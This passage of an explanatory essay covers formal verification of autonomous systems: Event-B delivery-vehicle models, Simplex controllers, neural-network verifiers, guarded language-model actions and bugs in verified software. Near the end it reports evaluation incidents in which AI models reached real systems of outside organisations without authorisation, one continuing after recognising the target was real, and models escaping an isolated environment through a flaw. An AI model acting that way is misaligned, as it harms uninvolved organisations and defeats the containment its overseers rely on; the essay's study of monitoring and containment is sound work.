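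More explanation doesn't reliably correct misplaced trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites a study of clinical decision support in which fuller explanations increased trust but could also lead people to rely on the system too much. People don't always learn from failures either. Akintunde and colleagues cite research in which people in high-risk situations trusted robots too much even after seeing them malfunction, whereas the imaginary investors changed their minds after a single result that was partly due to luck. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that a machine could correct trust that is too high or too low, for instance by justifying its instructions to someone who underestimates it. A machine that can raise trust can also raise it too far, so its estimate of its own abilities has to be accurate.

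One of the researchers behind the 2023 proposal has become more critical of relying on proof alone. Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, warns of "certification theatre", in which a system satisfies its formal requirements without addressing what people want to understand or control. She also objects to treating trust as a fixed invariant, because real trust grows with good experiences, falls after failures and sometimes recovers. She proposes that verification should cover how trust changes. With the symbols spelled out, her central formula is:

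```
always ( the user takes in evidence about the system
         → eventually the user's trust adapts to it, by a rule that meets agreed criteria )
```

Her objection applies to models in which the trust relation never changes, but not to an invariant like *backed*, which lets the customer start and stop trusting a vehicle and forbids only trust that the battery can't support. She is right, though, that the vehicle model leaves out how the customer's attitude changes.

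The new formula doesn't solve this either, because a customer who loses her misplaced trust in a vehicle only after ten failed deliveries still satisfies it. Somebody also has to supply the rule for how trust should adapt. In Salehi Fathabadi's example, the trusting agents are vehicles that rely on traffic signals, so a programmer can make them follow the rule. For a human customer, the formula is a claim about psychology, which a proof could only assume. Salehi Fathabadi presents the logic as a sketch, without an implementation or a study of users. More practically, she suggests involving affected people in writing the specification and telling them what was proved, under which assumptions and with what confidence.

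None of these studies measured appropriate reliance itself, but an experiment with the delivery vehicle could. Some participants would see the raw reading of 62 and others the cautious 54, and they would decide whether to send the vehicle or go to the shop themselves. They would lose real money for every failed delivery and every unnecessary trip. The researchers would know the true charge each time, so they could count both kinds of mistake. The cautious display should prevent failed deliveries as long as people believe it, but after a few weeks some may notice that the vehicle usually has more charge than the app displays and start adding the 8 units back.

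## When the AI partner is a learned system

So far, a modeller has written down and proved everything in the vehicle model. A real delivery vehicle would also contain neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. One might recognise pedestrians, another predict how much charge a run will use, and a language model might take orders in the app.

Dijkstra derived his maximum program from a postcondition that involved only the numbers x, y and m. Nobody can derive a pedestrian detector this way, because there is no such postcondition to start from. It would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a pedestrian, including a pedestrian who is half hidden by an umbrella. "A helpful answer" is no easier to define. Developers instead use labelled examples, which specify the right answer only for the inputs they include.

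The individual steps of training don't prove anything about the network either. A program adjusts the network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps that tend to reduce the average error on the examples. One step might correct twelve images and spoil three that the network used to get right, and in training that counts as progress. A refinement step that broke three guarantees would fail its proof obligations, even if it added twelve new ones.

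The missing definition matters less if the modeller starts from the whole vehicle. Suppose the vehicle travels at 5 metres per second, needs 10 metres to stop and takes 0.4 seconds to process an image. To avoid collisions, the detector must report every obstacle while it is still at least 12 metres away. The modeller can assume in a proof that the detector meets this requirement, but that leaves open how to build a network that does.

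Developers can still prove some properties of a system that contains a neural network. They can surround the network with a controller they have proved correct, prove a limited property of the network itself, or let a language model act only through events, with ordinary software checking each event's guard.

### A proved controller beside an unproved one

The self-driving car of Kobayashi and colleagues, which has to pull over on the hard shoulder, uses a design called the *Simplex architecture*. It has three parts:

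- an *advanced controller*, which drives well but may be a black box, for example because it plans its movements with machine learning,
- a *baseline controller*, which follows simple rules that a modeller can verify,
- a *decision module*, which switches between them.

The rules come from *responsibility-sensitive safety*. For each traffic situation, this approach defines a condition that the car must maintain and a response for when the condition is about to fail. Behind another car, the condition is a minimum distance and the response is comfortable braking:

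```
minimum distance  =  v² / (2 × comfortable braking)  −  w² / (2 × emergency braking)
                     (or 0 if this is negative)
```

Here v is the car's own speed and w is the speed of the car ahead. If both travel at 20 metres per second, and comfortable braking is 4 metres per second squared and emergency braking is 8, the distance is 50 − 25 = 25 metres. That leaves the following car room to stop comfortably if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can.

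Pulling over takes four stages: getting ready to merge, two lane changes, and stopping at the target. Earlier work had calculated the condition for each stage by working backwards from the last, much as Dijkstra did from a postcondition. Kobayashi and colleagues then modelled the stages in Event-B, with a separate chain of three machines for each stage they describe in detail.

**The whole car.** For the final stage, the most abstract machine has only the car's position and speed. Its invariants are that the car respects the speed limit, doesn't pass the target, and can still stop comfortably:

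```
remaining distance  ≥  speed² / (2 × comfortable braking)
```

A single event, *run*, moves the car to any physically possible position and speed that satisfy these conditions. The event trivially preserves the invariants because its guard requires exactly what they do. The refinements specify how a controller achieves this.

The second machine records which controller is active and splits *run* into four events, one for each combination of active controller before and after. A new invariant requires that, while the advanced controller is active, the car could still stop comfortably one control cycle later, even after accelerating as hard as possible. The decision module must look two cycles ahead because the car may spend one cycle accelerating, and the invariant must then hold again for the cycle after that.

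Suppose a cycle lasts one second, which is far too long for a real car but keeps the numbers simple. The car travels at 10 metres per second, accelerates at up to 1 metre per second squared and brakes comfortably at 2.

| Full acceleration for | Distance covered | Speed reached | Braking distance | Total needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 cycles | 0 m | 10 m/s | 25 m | 25 m |
| 1 cycle | 10.5 m | 11 m/s | 30.25 m | 40.75 m |
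| 2 cycles | 22 m | 12 m/s | 36 m | 58 m |

With 50 metres left, the invariant is true, but the decision module must order a switch to the baseline controller because 50 is less than 58. The advanced controller still drives for the current cycle. At worst, that cycle ends with 39.5 metres left and a speed of 11 metres per second, and the baseline controller can still stop in time.

The third machine describes how the baseline controller does this: it cruises for a calculated time and then brakes. In the worst case above, it cruises for 0.84 seconds and brakes for 5.5 seconds, stopping the car exactly at the target. The baseline controller's events now contain the actual motion instead of only requiring a safe result, and guard strengthening requires a proof that this motion leads to a result the earlier machines allow. The advanced controller's events hardly change. Each refinement adds detail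 to the baseline controller and the decision module but leaves the advanced controller a black box.

Kobayashi and colleagues had to discharge every proof obligation by hand because Rodin's automatic provers handle the real numbers in the model poorly. They expect this to improve as researchers connect Rodin to external solvers.

The proof assumes very little about the advanced controller, so a company could retrain or replace it without redoing the proof. But it does assume that the controller obeys the speed limit, which is part of the guard of *run* that the second machine keeps for the advanced controller. A network doesn't check guards, so the real car would need a device that limits its speed.

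The guarantee also covers only the hazards in the model. The machines for the final stage contain no other road users, so a lorry broken down 30 metres before the target would not trigger a switch. The machines for the lane change include a car ahead, but the proof assumes that this car keeps a constant speed and that changing lanes takes a fixed time. All the machines assume exact measurements. A car that overestimates the distance to the target by 5 metres will stop 5 metres too late, even if its decision module works perfectly.

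The invariants don't guarantee arrival either. An advanced controller that stops 60 metres before the target and stays there satisfies all of them, so the decision module doesn't intervene.

Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, describe a more general version of this design, in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted system and switches to a trusted one when it detects a violation. They warn that the monitor must detect the problem early enough for the trusted system to respond, which requires a detailed understanding of the machine's physical behaviour. The two-cycle rule meets that requirement for one hazard, running past the target. Every other hazard needs its own analysis, and they cite a study that lists 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles.

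### Proving something about the network itself

Network verifiers take a trained network and try to prove that, for every input in a given set, the output satisfies a given condition. This is post-hoc verification, since training has already finished. A very small network shows how it works. Suppose it estimates the extra charge y, in tens of units, that a load of x crates requires:

```
h₁ = max(0, x)
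h₂ = max(0, x − 1)
y  = h₁ − h₂
```

The developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 for loads between 0 and 2. The simplest method calculates a range for each line separately. This puts h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. Because this range extends above 1.5, it doesn't prove the bound.

The method fails because it ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x. A better verifier keeps track of this and splits the problem at x = 1. When x ≤ 1, h₂ is 0, so y = x ≤ 1. When x > 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The property is therefore true for every load in the range, including fractions of a crate that nobody tested.

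Each split can double the number of cases, so verifiers try to settle as much as possible by calculating bounds and split only when they have to. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools have converged on this combination, running on graphics processors. The competition gives an idea of the problems that researchers now attempt:

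| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The turn advice meets set conditions over ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in an expected range |
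| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | The label stays the same under small pixel changes |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if between one and all 150,528 pixel values change |

The competition's organisers set the problems, and a tool scores only when it settles one within the time limit. On the main benchmarks, the winning tool settled 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082. That count excludes the vision transformers, the traffic-sign networks and VGG-16, which were in a separate track. The tools have improved considerably since the aircraft networks were first verified. That verification took from seconds to days per property, and some attempts never finished, whereas the competition allows just under two minutes.

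A year later, the competition had grown to 3,618 problems on 553 networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network was still VGG-16. A new specification format can also express properties that compare two runs of the same network, such as "a heavier load never lowers the estimate". That property is useful for an energy estimator and doesn't require knowing how much energy a run actually uses.

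The properties are often much narrower than the word "verified" suggests. One benchmark, for a robot that recognises objects indoors, tests whether the label stays the same when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The two vision transformers label only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. A proof that small changes don't affect one image's label doesn't cover any other image. For a pedestrian detector, such proofs would cover small variations of the photographs chosen for verification, but not a person in a costume who appears in none of them.

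Some benchmarks try to cover more meaningful variations. In one, a network generates pictures of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the two distances roughly agree for every picture the first network can generate within a given range. The result applies to real roads only to the extent that the generated pictures resemble them. For example, if the generator never produces fog, the proof doesn't cover foggy conditions.

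The verifiers themselves can be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues describe two benchmarks designed to catch this, one with answers known in advance and one in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find. They also found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. The tool that placed second in 2026 was written largely with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code over two months. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that an independent checker could confirm, though Kaulen and colleagues name that as a long-term goal.

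### Language models that can only request proved events

Ordinary software can limit what a language model does without anyone verifying the model's parameters. Suppose customers place orders by chatting with a model that can act only by requesting the event *commit* with a person, a vehicle and a task. The software checks the event's guard and refuses the request if the guard is false.

The invariant proof for *commit* covers all parameter values that satisfy the guard, so it holds however the language model produced them. The model may misinterpret the customer's request, or someone may prompt it to order twenty deliveries as a prank, but the reserved charge will never exceed the charge in the battery.

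This depends on the implementation meeting three conditions. The event must be the language model's only way to act, because a model that can also run commands on the company's server could change the reservations directly. The software must check the guard against the vehicle's own reports rather than against what the language model writes about them. Nothing may change between the check and the action. If 62 units are free and two requests for 40 arrive together, both will pass if the software checks both before recording either. An Event-B event happens all at once, but the programmer has to make the code behave that way.

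Even then, the guard doesn't protect the customer from a misunderstanding. Suppose she writes that she has run out of her tablets and that some milk would be nice too. The vehicle is fully charged, which the cautious display shows as 92 units. The language model orders the grocery run first, which reserves 40 units and leaves 52. The app then refuses the pharmacy run because that run needs 55. Every action satisfies its guard, but the customer gets the milk and not the tablets she needs.

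The modeller could add priorities to the machine and require urgent tasks to come first, but the language model would still decide which task to label urgent. A confirmation step is more useful, with a message such as "Grocery run. No charge will be left for the pharmacy. Send?" The guarantee then relies on the customer reading the message, an assumption the company can at least test.

A small verified network could also screen messages before they reach the language model. One benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe takes this approach, using networks of about 4,000 parameters to classify sentences. One of these networks deals with people asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each such sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rephrasings, converted them to points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew a box around the points. The verifier then tries to prove that the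 network classifies everything in the box correctly. The proof does not cover the separate language model that converts words to points, so a rephrasing can land outside the box, where there is no guarantee.

### A correct check with a wrong estimate

So far, the vehicle model has assumed that each task uses a fixed amount of charge. Suppose a network instead estimates the charge each run needs from the route, the load and the weather. The vehicle has 62 units of charge, with none reserved, and the app displays 54. On a cold evening, the network estimates that the grocery run will need 40 units, but the run actually needs 65.

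The software compares 40 with 54 and accepts the order. In the model, the delivery subtracts 40 units of charge and leaves 22. The actual vehicle runs out of charge 3 units before the end of the run, although the battery gauge is accurate and the guard is correct. The false assumption is that a run never uses more charge than the listed amount, which was easy to overlook while that amount was a constant.

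Kobayashi and colleagues suggest dealing with sensing errors by separating the perceived value from the true one, making an assumption about the difference, and deriving a safety margin from it. The same method works for the estimator. With a margin of m units, the proof becomes:

```
ASSUMPTION   true need  ≤  estimate + m
GUARD        estimate + m  ≤  shown(v) − reserved(v)
INVARIANT    shown(v)  ≤  charge(v)
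⊢
             true need  ≤  charge(v) − reserved(v)
```

A margin of 10 isn't enough, because 40 + 10 is still less than 54. A margin of 25 covers the error, and the app correctly refuses the order. But the app would also refuse any run with an estimate above 67, even with a full battery.

The company has to choose the margin from measurements. If it has measured only summer trips, even a thousand of them provide little evidence about a cold evening.

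Verifying the network might not help. A verifier could prove that the estimate stays between 35 and 45 for every small change in the route, load and temperature, even though the estimate is wrong by 25 units. It would be more useful to prove that the estimate is at least 65 for this route and load whenever the temperature is below freezing, but somebody would first have to drive the route in the cold to learn that 65 is right.

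The vehicle can also monitor itself during the trip. Suppose it uses energy evenly along the route, and turning back takes as much energy as it has used so far. After a quarter of the route, it has used about 16 units instead of the expected 10. It has 46 left and needs about 49 to finish, so it should turn back, and it will get home with about 30 left. If it waits until halfway, it has used 32.5 units and has only 29.5 left, too little to return. Sifakis and Harel warn about this problem. A monitor that first checks the battery at the halfway point detects the error correctly, but too late for the vehicle to get home.

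Turning back protects the vehicle, but the groceries don't arrive. The commitment machine has no event for giving up on an order, so the modeller must add one that withdraws both the commitment and the customer's trust. The app should also tell the customer that her order isn't coming, since the proof doesn't inform her.

### How far construction can extend

The proof with the margin is an example of what Sifakis and Harel call *relative verification*, in which developers verify the parts of a system that don't use AI and assume that the AI parts are correct. They consider it the best verification available for systems that contain both kinds of parts. They add that someone must define what "correct" means for a learned part, presumably as a statement about probabilities.

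Such a statement can be combined with the proof. If at most one trip in 1,000 needs more charge than the estimate plus the margin, then at most one trip in 1,000 runs out, provided the other assumptions hold. The failures may be clustered, however. A single cold evening could strand half the fleet, and months could then pass without a failure.

Sifakis and Harel doubt that refinement can organise the development of a whole autonomous system. Refinement assumes that developers know the requirements from the start and can divide them among the components, which they consider unrealistic for machines in unpredictable surroundings. They prefer a *hybrid design* that combines learned components with decision-making based on explicit models. They think that proof suits short-term goals such as avoiding collisions, but that only simulation and testing can realistically validate the whole system.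 They argue that proving each vehicle safe isn't enough, because four vehicles that all obey the right-of-way rule can wait for each other forever at a four-way stop.

Their conclusion that formal verification of a system's global properties is infeasible seems too broad. The battery invariants, for example, apply to a fleet of any size. Their example is convincing for properties that depend on how vehicles interact in traffic. Even for those properties, though, they point out that a low accident rate per simulated mile proves little unless someone can explain how simulated miles relate to real ones.

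ter Beek and colleagues see more room for construction if the guarantees change. Their "X" stands for properties other than correctness, such as reliability or energy use, and for learned parts they expect guarantees that hold with high probability. When a monitor detects a failure and somebody corrects the system, they also want some assurance that the new version is better than the old one. One project they introduce applies formal methods to spacecraft software that combines rules with learned components to detect and repair faults.

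The energy estimator shows why that assurance is needed. Retraining it on data from cold evenings might correct the 25-unit error but make its summer estimates worse. The proof with the margin would remain valid because it doesn't depend on how the network works, but the company would have to measure the margin again. Any property a verifier had proved about the old network would need a new proof.

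Some researchers already train networks with proof in mind. Kaulen and colleagues include networks trained to be easier to verify, and a benchmark called cersyve in which a network learns a *safety certificate*, a rule that marks which states of a machine are safe. The verifier has to prove that every marked state meets the safety constraints and that the machine never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. The second condition is invariant preservation, as in Event-B. Training finds the invariant, the step Dijkstra said needed invention, and a separate program proves it for every state in a bounded range.

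The certificates in that benchmark have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and describe machines with two to six state variables. A battery controller could plausibly fit within those limits, but a pedestrian detector wouldn't. Even with a much faster verifier, someone would still have to specify which images contain a pedestrian.

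## From a proved model to a system in use

In the latest formal model of the vehicle, the app never displays more charge than the battery holds. The real vehicle runs compiled code on a processor, reads its charge from a gauge and is parked outside in cold weather. The proof helps the customer only if every assumption connecting the model to the real vehicle holds, and each assumption needs its own evidence.

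| Link | What the proof assumes | Evidence that can support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model to code | The program does what the events do | Refinement down to code, a trusted translator, tests against the model |
| Code to machine instructions | The compiler preserves the program's meaning | A verified compiler, tests of the compiled program |
| Processor and memory | Instructions run as documented | Hardware that detects its own faults |
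| Messages | Reports arrive once, in order and unaltered | Numbered reports, tests on a faulty network |
| Battery gauge | The reading equals the charge | Calibration, comparison with a second measurement |
| Surroundings | At most 8 units drain between readings, and nothing drains the reserve | Measurements in every season, monitoring in use |

### From events to a running processor

Whole numbers in Event-B have no upper limit, but the numbers in a program usually do. Suppose a programmer translates the model by hand and rearranges the condition for accepting an order:

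```
model:    cost(t) ≤ shown(v) − reserved(v)
program:  cost(t) + reserved(v) ≤ shown(v)
```

In ordinary arithmetic the two conditions are equivalent. A fully charged vehicle appears in the app as 92, and after two grocery orders it has reserved 80 units. A third customer orders the pharmacy run, which needs 55. The sum is 135, but if the program stores it in a signed byte, which holds only numbers from −128 to 127, it becomes −121. That is less than 92, so the program accepts an order for 55 units when only 12 are free.

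The B method guards against this in its last refinement, which may use only bounded numbers and constructs that translate directly into a programming language. The developer has to prove that no calculation leaves the permitted range, and a translator then generates the code. An Event-B modeller can add a similar proof obligation, that every intermediate result fits into a byte, and the proof would fail for the sum above.

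The translator and the compiler are programs too, and either could introduce an error after the last proof. One remedy is a verified compiler such as CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave like the C program it compiles. Researchers who found thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers also found CompCert substantially more reliable. Processors can also fail, for instance when a memory cell flips. Nobody can prove this won't happen, but a *coded processor* stores every value with a check code, so a fault almost always produces a mismatch and the system can stop. Stopping is safe for a train and usually for a delivery vehicle, but not for an aircraft.

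### Two early industrial successes

The best-known application of the B method is line 14 of the Paris metro, a driverless line that opened in 1998. Its developers used B for the safety-critical software on the trains and beside the track, and ran that software on coded processors. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), they wrote over 110,000 lines of B, from which they generated 86,000 lines of Ada. After the proofs, nobody detected a bug during functional validation, integration, on-site tests or operation.

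*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, reports how much work the proofs took. The project had 27,800 proof obligations, and people had to prove 8.1% of them (about 2,250) interactively. This took 7.1 person-months, or roughly 15 proofs per working day. The 7.1 person-months don't include writing the 110,000 lines of B, which was presumably much more work. The developers proved only the properties relevant to safety, so a train that waited too long at a platform would not have violated anything they proved.

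The claim that nobody found any bugs comes from CLEARSY, the maker of the B tool. Its *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the software still controls trains after the line's latest extension. A quarter of a century of service is still strong evidence, but the line has advantages that a delivery vehicle lacks. It runs in its own tunnels, platform doors keep people off the track, and the operator controls every train on it.

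RATP, the operator of the Paris metro, had come to formal methods through a project in which the code was written first. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, recounts that a train control system for the RER A commuter line already had more than 60,000 lines of Modula-2 when people began to worry about its safety. RATP then described the finished code in the formal notation Z, a process called "retro-modelling". This work uncovered more than ten unsafe scenarios before the system entered service in 1989.

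After line 14, RATP had to remove a clause about proof from its tender documents, because only two suppliers used B and European procurement rules required fair competition. It could no longer insist on correctness by construction, so it went back to modelling software that suppliers had already developed by their own methods. An operator can still demand proof after development, even from a supplier that does not use refinement.

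The other standard example is Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room. The US National Security Agency commissioned it as a demonstration. Its developers called their process "Correctness by Construction", but they used the term in the looser sense that doesn't require a chain of proved refinements.

AdaCore, which sells tools for the Ada language, lists 9,939 lines of code, 260 person-days of work and four defects discovered since delivery. The developers' original report listed zero defects. Independent testers logged two failures, but both were omissions from the user manual. Four defects in almost 10,000 lines is still a very low rate. But the earlier count of zero depended on how much the system had been tested and used by then, and the developers had connected it only to simulated peripherals. *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) makes a different complaint. Its writer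 read a small part of the published code and "was not impressed", which is possible even if the code is correct, since a proof doesn't make a program pleasant to read or easy to change.

### Where verified systems had bugs

Both success stories come largely from people with an interest in the method. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, went looking for failures instead. They spent more than eight months on three research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. They read the code, tested it on unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

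| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code between the verified part and the operating system | 11 | A server assumed that one read operation returns a whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The last row supports the case for verification. These protocols are hard to implement, and Fonseca and colleagues found many recorded protocol-level bugs in mature systems without proofs. The proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered. Most of the bugs in the verified systems were in a few hundred lines of connecting code, and nine of the 11 in the first row made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had none of these 11.

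One bug in Chapar made its servers accept duplicate messages and apply the update again each time. The delivery vehicle's system could have a similar problem. In the vehicle model, the event *report* sets the reading to the current charge, and no message can arrive late or twice. On a real network, an old report of 62 units might arrive a second time, just after a new report of 50. The app would then display 54 for a vehicle with 50 units or fewer. Numbering the reports and ignoring any older than the latest would solve this, but the programmer could not have learned from the proof that this was necessary.

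The vehicle model also has a counterpart to the bug in IronFleet's specification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew the specification didn't cover this. The vehicle model rejects a second order only while the first is pending. If a duplicate of the customer's order arrives after the delivery, the vehicle sets off with another five kilograms of groceries without violating any invariant.

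A third bug affected a function in Verdi that the developers had generated from verified code. The function was logically correct, but it ran out of memory and crashed when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof had assumed unlimited memory, but nobody had written that assumption down.

Fonseca and colleagues then built test tools for these boundaries, and the tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool deliberately damages the program and checks whether the proof fails, much like deleting a guard from an Event-B event. Fonseca and colleagues caution that three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample. In a mailing-list reply, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects to the comparison with unverified systems. He wants to know which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of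 effort, which would require comparing verified systems with others that had received just as much testing. The study doesn't make that comparison, but it does show that a team with a proof should spend its remaining testing effort on the boundaries.

### Keeping a proof valid

These results are old, and language models have since made both code and proofs much easier to produce, but the gap between model and code remains. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a 2026 article by the software testing company Antithesis, examines implementations of Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. The article credits the specification with preventing a great many bugs. But people or language models still write the production code from it, and that code is only as sound as their assumptions. The article also warns that formal specifications are rarely complete.

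Proofs also have to be maintained, because a company changes its software every few weeks and a proof about last month's version doesn't apply to this month's. The line 14 figures cover the original proofs, not their maintenance. The proofs that Claude produced for 123 open-source libraries concern particular compiled versions, so every new release has to be proved again. That may take little work now if the new proof is much like the old one. If a change to the software has made the property false, somebody has to decide whether to repair the code or the specification.

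Provers change as well. Automatic provers search for proofs using rules of thumb, so an update that helps with most formulas may make them fail on a few they could prove before. Those theorems are still true, but the team has to find other proofs or keep the old version of the prover and justify its continued use.

Modellers can reduce this work by using a named constant in place of a specific number. If the number 8 appears in the vehicle's formulas, changing it to 12 affects the invariant *delay*, the definition of shown(v) and the guard for driving, and every proof that uses them has to run again. If the modeller instead writes a constant *margin*, with the single axiom that it isn't negative, one set of proofs covers every value that satisfies the axiom, and only the evidence for the chosen number has to change.

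Large verified systems that survive years of ordinary maintenance are still more of a goal than an established fact. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann describes a scale that runs from toy examples and isolated lemmas to maintained codebases and artefacts that survive "real-world change". She notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and the programme is a bet that AI can change this.

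### Watching the assumptions

The number 8 came from measurements in mild weather. On a freezing night, a parked vehicle can lose 12 units between two readings, while the app still subtracts 8. For the grocery run, which needs 40 units, this matters in a narrow band:

| Last reading | Displayed | Lowest real charge in the cold | Grocery run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 44 | 40 | accepted, and still possible |
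| 51 | 43 | 39 | accepted, but may fall 1 unit short |
| 48 | 40 | 36 | accepted, but may fall 4 units short |
| 47 | 39 | 35 | refused |

A vehicle whose last reading was 62 isn't affected, so the company could go much of a winter without noticing that one of its assumptions is false.

The simplest monitor compares each new reading with the previous one and raises an alarm if the charge has fallen by more than 8. It detects the problem reliably but late, because the app has already been overstating the charge by the time the new reading arrives. A thermometer can give earlier warning. If the company's winter measurements show that the drain exceeds 8 only below 3 °C, the app can raise the margin to 12 as the temperature approaches that level. A reading of 48 would then appear as 36, and the app would refuse the order. This still relies on an assumption, now about how temperature affects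 the drain, so the first monitor should stay on.

Raising the margin while the system is running can't violate *delay*, because it only makes *delay* easier to satisfy. Lowering the margin can violate *delay*, so the app should lower it only when a new report arrives.

The larger margin still doesn't make the display safe, because the app never displays less than the reserved charge. Suppose a parked vehicle has exactly 40 units of charge left, all reserved for the groceries. If the cold drains 12 units, the vehicle has 28 left, but the app displays 40 whatever the margin is.

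The modeller could have found this without waiting for winter, by adding an event for the loss:

```
leak:  any v, d   when 1 ≤ d ≤ charge(v)
                       and reading(v) ≤ charge(v) − d + margin
                  then charge(v) := charge(v) − d
```

The second condition keeps *delay* true. But the invariant *covered*, that the reserve never exceeds the charge, now fails in the case above. As with *lose*, a stronger guard would make the invariant provable but misdescribe the battery. Reserving 12 extra units for each vehicle wouldn't be enough either, since a vehicle parked through several readings can lose 12 each time. The accurate repair is to let a commitment fail and have the vehicle detect the failure before it leaves.

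Each assumption therefore needs a monitor, and each monitor needs a *fallback*, something safe to do when the assumption fails:

| Assumption | Monitor | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drain between readings stays within the margin | Compare successive readings, watch the temperature | Raise the margin, or accept orders only on a new reading |
| The reserve is in the battery | Compare each reading with the reserved charge | Recharge, or withdraw the commitment and tell the customer |
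| The gauge is accurate | Compare the fall in the reading with the distance driven | Take the vehicle out of service |
| Reports arrive in order | Check their numbers, and notice when one is overdue | Display "unknown" and refuse orders |

The third row covers a failure that the first would miss. A gauge stuck at 62 shows no drain, so the drain monitor raises no alarm. Two monitors that rely on the same sensor can fail together, so the designer should look for such pairs.

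Finally, the vehicle checks again before each task whether the customer's trust is still justified:

```
before vehicle v leaves on task t for person p:
   ability      a new reading is at least cost(t), for today's temperature
   commitment   (p, v, t) is still committed
   knowledge    p's app displays the new reading
   assumptions  no monitor has raised an alarm
if any of these fails:
   recharge and check again, or withdraw trust and commitment and tell p
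```

The first three lines apply the 2023 proposal's layers of actual trust to one trip on one evening. In the example with 28 units, the check fails on the first line, and the customer learns at home that her groceries will be late. Without the check, she would find out when the vehicle got stranded halfway. The check can't catch anything that goes wrong after departure, so monitoring has to continue on the road.

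### A false assumption about isolation

An assumption nobody monitors can stay false for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of Claude's hacking ability that were supposed to run on machines without internet access. Anthropic told the models they had no access, and both Anthropic and the outside partner whose test environment it used believed this. The machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

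The earliest incident dates from April 2026. Anthropic discovered all three in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic had run the models without its usual safeguards against misuse to measure what they could do, and it writes that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. The safety argument therefore depended almost entirely on the assumption that the test was contained.

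Anthropic itself says two safeguards were missing: checking every route to the internet before the tests began, and monitoring the logs while the tests ran. For the vehicle, the equivalents are the check before departure and monitoring on the road. The internet check can be as simple as trying to reach an outside address from the test machine and not starting the tests if the address responds.

The models' own judgement was not a reliable substitute. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but an older one recognised the same thing and carried on. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and they mostly interpreted what they found to fit that description. Anthropic distinguishes this from OpenAI's case, in which the models broke out of an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. That isolation was in place at the start, so a connection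 test beforehand would have passed. An assumption about something that a capable system can change needs monitoring for as long as the system runs.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

A battery can be described by a few measurable numbers, but people disagree about whether guarantees of this kind can extend to powerful AI systems acting in the open world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides evidence that the system satisfies the specification in that world model. The vehicle's Event-B machine, its invariants and Rodin are small versions of these components, in that order.

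Andrew Dickson criticised the first component in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024). He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could start. Even with such rules, one would need accurate data about the present state of the world, which is very hard to get. He finds it puzzling that leading researchers dismiss limits that engineers have understood for decades. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says guarantees that depend on biology would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since we don't even know what much of our own RNA does. He favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for other AI safety work, and he doubts that systems restricted in this way could compete with generally capable ones.

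Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The disagreement is partly about what the proposal claims. Dickson describes its advocates as believing in proofs that reduce failure rates to zero. Defenders replied that the 2024 paper allows for probabilities and a range of verifiers, of which a formal proof is only the strictest.

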